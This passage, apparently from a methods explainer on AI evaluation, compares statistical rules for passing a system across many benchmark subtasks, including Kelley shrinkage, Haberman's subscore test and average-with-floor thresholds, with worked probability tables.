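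A hierarchical model extends Kelley's idea to subtasks of different sizes. It assumes that a system's true scores on the subtasks come from a common distribution, estimates the mean and spread of that distribution from all the results, and then moves each score towards the mean, moving it further when its standard error is larger. Suppose the mean is 85%, the true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the system scores 70% in one subject. The estimate for that subject is 77% if it has 100 questions and 71% if it has 1,500, because chance can explain much less of the gap in the larger sample.

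Under the model, with 100 questions, the true score has about a 71% chance of being at least 75%. An evaluator issuing a certificate could require a higher probability, while one using the score to trigger safeguards could act on a much lower one.

### Does a subtask score add anything?

Sometimes the total predicts a true subtask score better than the subtask score itself does. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed guidelines for deciding when a subscore, the score on one part of a test, is worth reporting. The test compares two estimates of the true subscore, one from the observed subscore and the other from the total. A subscore adds value if

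reliability of the subscore > (correlation between true subscore and true total)² × reliability of the total.

Each side is the proportion by which that estimate reduces the mean squared error, compared with giving everyone the average subscore.

Sinharay and colleagues illustrate the two estimates with an imaginary trainee teacher who gets 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4. With a reliability of 0.85, Kelley's formula gives 13.1. An estimate based only on the trainee's total score, which is close to average, gives 18.3. The best combination of the two gives 14.4.

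The same exam has four subscores of 30 questions each. Only mathematics passes Haberman's test, with 0.85 for the subscore against 0.76 for the total. Science fails, with 0.72 against 0.79. In a survey that Sinharay and colleagues cite, 16 of 25 operational tests had no subscore that added value. Simulations suggested that, to add value, a subscore needs roughly 20 questions and a true-score correlation below about 0.85 with the other subscores.

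A subscore based on many questions can still be less informative than the total score. One reading test had a 55-question vocabulary subscore with a reliability of 0.85, but the total score predicted true vocabulary scores slightly better, at 0.87, because the two parts of the test measured nearly the same thing.

Sinharay and colleagues also divided the trainee teachers' exam into three short forms, each with ten science questions. Of the 6,035 people who scored in about the bottom quarter in science on one form, 34% scored above that range on another and 49% on the third. A school that sent all of them to extra science lessons would have wasted many people's time.

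Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer a shortcut:

value = 1.15 + 0.51r₁ − 0.67r₂,

where r₁ is the subscore's reliability and r₂ is the correlation of its true scores with those on the rest of the test. A result above one means that the subscore adds value. If a subject score has a reliability of 0.9, for example, r₂ must be below about 0.91.

Feinberg and Wainer report that the equation and Haberman's method agree on all 12 subscores in their examples. But in their printed figures, two of the 12 are slightly above 1 by Haberman's method and slightly below 1 by the equation, so the equation is safer for a first check than for a close decision.

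The reliabilities and correlations in Haberman's test describe a population of test-takers, but an AI evaluator may have results from only a few dozen models, many of them closely related. According to *Added Value of Subscores* (2026), Haberman's method doesn't account for this kind of sampling error. Sinharay (2019) shows how to add statistical tests that do.

A more serious problem is that the test measures accuracy averaged over the whole population. A law score could add nothing for 99 models whose legal ability matches their general ability, and still be the only sign that the hundredth has no legal ability. Failing Haberman's test is therefore a good reason not to publish a profile of every model's strengths and weaknesses, but a weaker reason to stop looking for gaps.

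### Can this hide a real weakness?

Kelley's formula can hide a gap for the same reason that it reduces noise. Take the system with a true score of 90% in 56 subjects and 60% in the other. Its mean is 89.5% and the reliability of its subject scores is about 0.63. If it scores exactly 60% in the weak subject, the estimate is

0.63 × 60 + 0.37 × 89.5 = 71%,

which is 11 points too high.

In *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, Brennan (2012) objects to regressed estimates in general because they tend to be higher than the true scores of people who score below the mean and lower than those of people who score above it. A person also has a different estimate for each comparison group. Similarly, a virology score could move towards the mean of all 57 subjects or of only the biology subjects, and the choice could decide whether the system passes.

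Defenders can reply that the estimates are still closer to the truth on average, because the reduction in noise outweighs the bias. Other researchers have questioned the validity of subscores that borrow information in this way, and Haberman, Sinharay and Wainer have argued that this is not a problem. But an evaluator who sets a minimum cares especially about the lowest scores, and accuracy on average is less reassuring for those.

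A better reply is to borrow information only when the scores are compatible. Sinharay and colleagues describe one such method, Yen's 1987 objective performance index. It predicts each subscore from performance on the whole test and blends the prediction with the observed score. If the two differ significantly, it uses the observed score alone.

An evaluator could turn this idea into a pass rule that excuses a subject score below 75% if it is less than four standard errors below the system's own mean. For the system at 80% everywhere, the rule excuses scores between 64% and 75%. For the system with a mean of 89.5%, four standard errors below the mean is about 77%, so the rule excuses no score below 75%.

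### The shape of the pass region

If a chart shows a system's scores in two subjects, one on each axis, the every-subtask rule passes everything above and to the right of a square corner, while an average rule passes everything above a sloping line. Lord (1962), in *Cutting scores and errors of measurement*, asked which shape is best when the scores contain errors, and concluded that the arguments for separate cut-offs don't apply in theory to imperfect measurements. Lord reached the same conclusions with a second mathematical model in a follow-up that year. Yocarini explains that separate cut-offs on observed scores are not optimal even when the standard for true scores is a separate cut-off on each.

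For example, suppose that across AI systems, true scores in law and chemistry each have a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 8 points, that the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, and that each observed score has a standard error of 4 points. The evaluator wants to pass every system that is more likely than not to have true scores of at least 75% in both subjects.

| Observed score in law | Observed score needed in chemistry |
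|---|---|
| 76% | 76% |
| 95% | 68% |
| 100% | 66% |

A system close to the limit in both subjects needs slightly more than 75% in each, because it could be too weak in either one. A system with an excellent law score can pass with a chemistry score well below 75%, because systems excellent at law are rarely bad at chemistry. The best pass region therefore has a rounded corner and a sloping edge, even though the standard for true scores has a square corner.

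The slope depends on the correlation between true scores. If they were uncorrelated, a system with 95% in law would still need about 74% in chemistry. The slope also depends on the assumption that true scores are normally distributed. If most systems were equally good at everything but a few had one large gap, a low chemistry score beside an excellent law score would suggest a gap, and the evaluator should not excuse the low score.

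Kroc and Olvera Astivia (2021), in *The Importance of Thinking Multivariately When Setting Subscale Cutoff Scores*, also argue against setting cut-offs one at a time. They consider people within 0.2 standard deviations of a cut-off to be unreliably classified. With a cut-off one standard deviation below the mean, that is about 9% of people when there is one subscale and 16% when there are two uncorrelated ones. They prove that separate cut-offs become less informative as subscales are added, and recommend cut-offs that account for how the subscales vary together.

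The direction of that result is right, but their most striking figure exaggerates its size. They say that no more than about 10% of people are reliably classified when there are ten uncorrelated subscales with limits two standard deviations either side of the mean. That figure counts only people inside the largest sphere that fits within the limits. Many people outside the sphere are still far from every limit. Of those who pass, only about 24% are within 0.2 standard deviations of a limit, the distance used earlier to define "close".

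### The rules compared

The next table applies all these rules to three systems, each tested on 57 subjects with 100 questions per subject. The first two have true scores above 75% in every subject and should pass. The third has a severe weakness and should fail. The figures are exact binomial results or close approximations, except in the last two rows. The figures there are rougher because those rules depend on each system's own mean or spread.

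| Rule | 80% in every subject | 85% in every subject | 90%, but 60% in one subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every subject at least 75% | 0.5% | 84% | 0.1% |
| Mean at least 75% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Mean at least 75%, every subject at least 70% | 71% | 99.8% | 2% |
| Mean at least 75%, every subject at least 65% | 99% | almost 100% | 18% |
| At least 54 subjects at 75% or more | 25% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
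| At least 52 subjects at 75% or more (tenth percentile at least 75%) | 62% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Mean of the six lowest at least 75% | 4% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 19 merged groups, each at least 75% | 76% | almost 100% | 99% |
| Kelley's estimate at least 75% in every subject | over 99% | almost 100% | about 24% |
| Mean at least 75%, no subject both below 75% and four standard errors below the mean | over 99% | over 99% | 0.1% |

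The count, percentile, worst-tenth and merging rules nearly always pass the system with the gap, so they can't be relied on to find a single severe weakness. They suit an evaluator who worries about many moderate weaknesses.

The rule in the last row makes the fewest errors, but its success here depends on the third system's high scores in its other subjects. If those scores were 80% instead of 90%, the system would pass about a quarter of the time. The rule can also fail a system for improving. A system with 72% in chemistry passes if it scores 80% in every other subject but fails if it scores 90% in them. Under the theory of intersection-union tests, this kind of result is expected from rules that beat the simple minimum. Kelley's estimate has a milder form of the same problem, because a higher score in one subject can increase the spread and so reduce the correction in another.

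Among the rules that never penalise a higher score, an average with a floor best catches the severe weakness without failing good systems. A floor of 68% fails the uniform 80% system about 8% of the time and passes the system with the gap about 6% of the time. The average requirement is still needed to catch systems that are slightly too weak in every subject. With a floor of 65% alone, a system at 74% in every subject would pass about 37% of the time, and also requiring a 75% average cuts that to less than 5%.

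The floor works because 60% is far below 80%. No floor could separate nearly as well the 80% system from one with a true score of 70% in its weak subject. With a floor of 68%, the 70% subject would pass about 70% of the time, so detecting a smaller gap requires more questions.

### With ten subtasks

With ten subjects of 100 questions each, good systems have fewer chances to fail, and a single weakness affects every kind of average more. The third system now scores 90% in nine subjects and 60% in the tenth.

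| Rule | 80% in every subject | 90%, but 60% in one subject |
|---|---|---|
| Every subject at least 75% | 40% | 0.1% |
| Mean at least 75%, every subject at least 70% | 94% | 2% |
| Mean at least 75%, every subject at least 65% | 99.9% | 18% |
| At least nine subjects at 75% or more | 78% | almost 100% |
| Five merged pairs, each at least 75% | 84% | 54% |
| Kelley's estimate at least 75% in every subject | about 96% | about 1% |
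| Mean at least 75%, no subject both below 75% and four standard errors below the mean | over 99% | 0.2% |

With ten subjects, the worst tenth is a single subject, so the tenth percentile and the mean of the worst tenth both become the every-subtask rule and no longer need separate rows.

With ten subjects, an average with a floor is still the best of the simple rules, but the evaluator can set the floor higher. A 70% floor wrongly fails the 80% system only 6% of the time, compared with 29% when there are 57 subjects. Kelley's estimate improves even more, and now makes slightly fewer errors of both kinds than the 70% floor. One bad score out of ten accounts for most of the spread between subjects, which raises the reliability from 0.63 to about 0.90. Kelley's estimate therefore adjusts a score of 60% in the weak subject to 63% instead of 71%.
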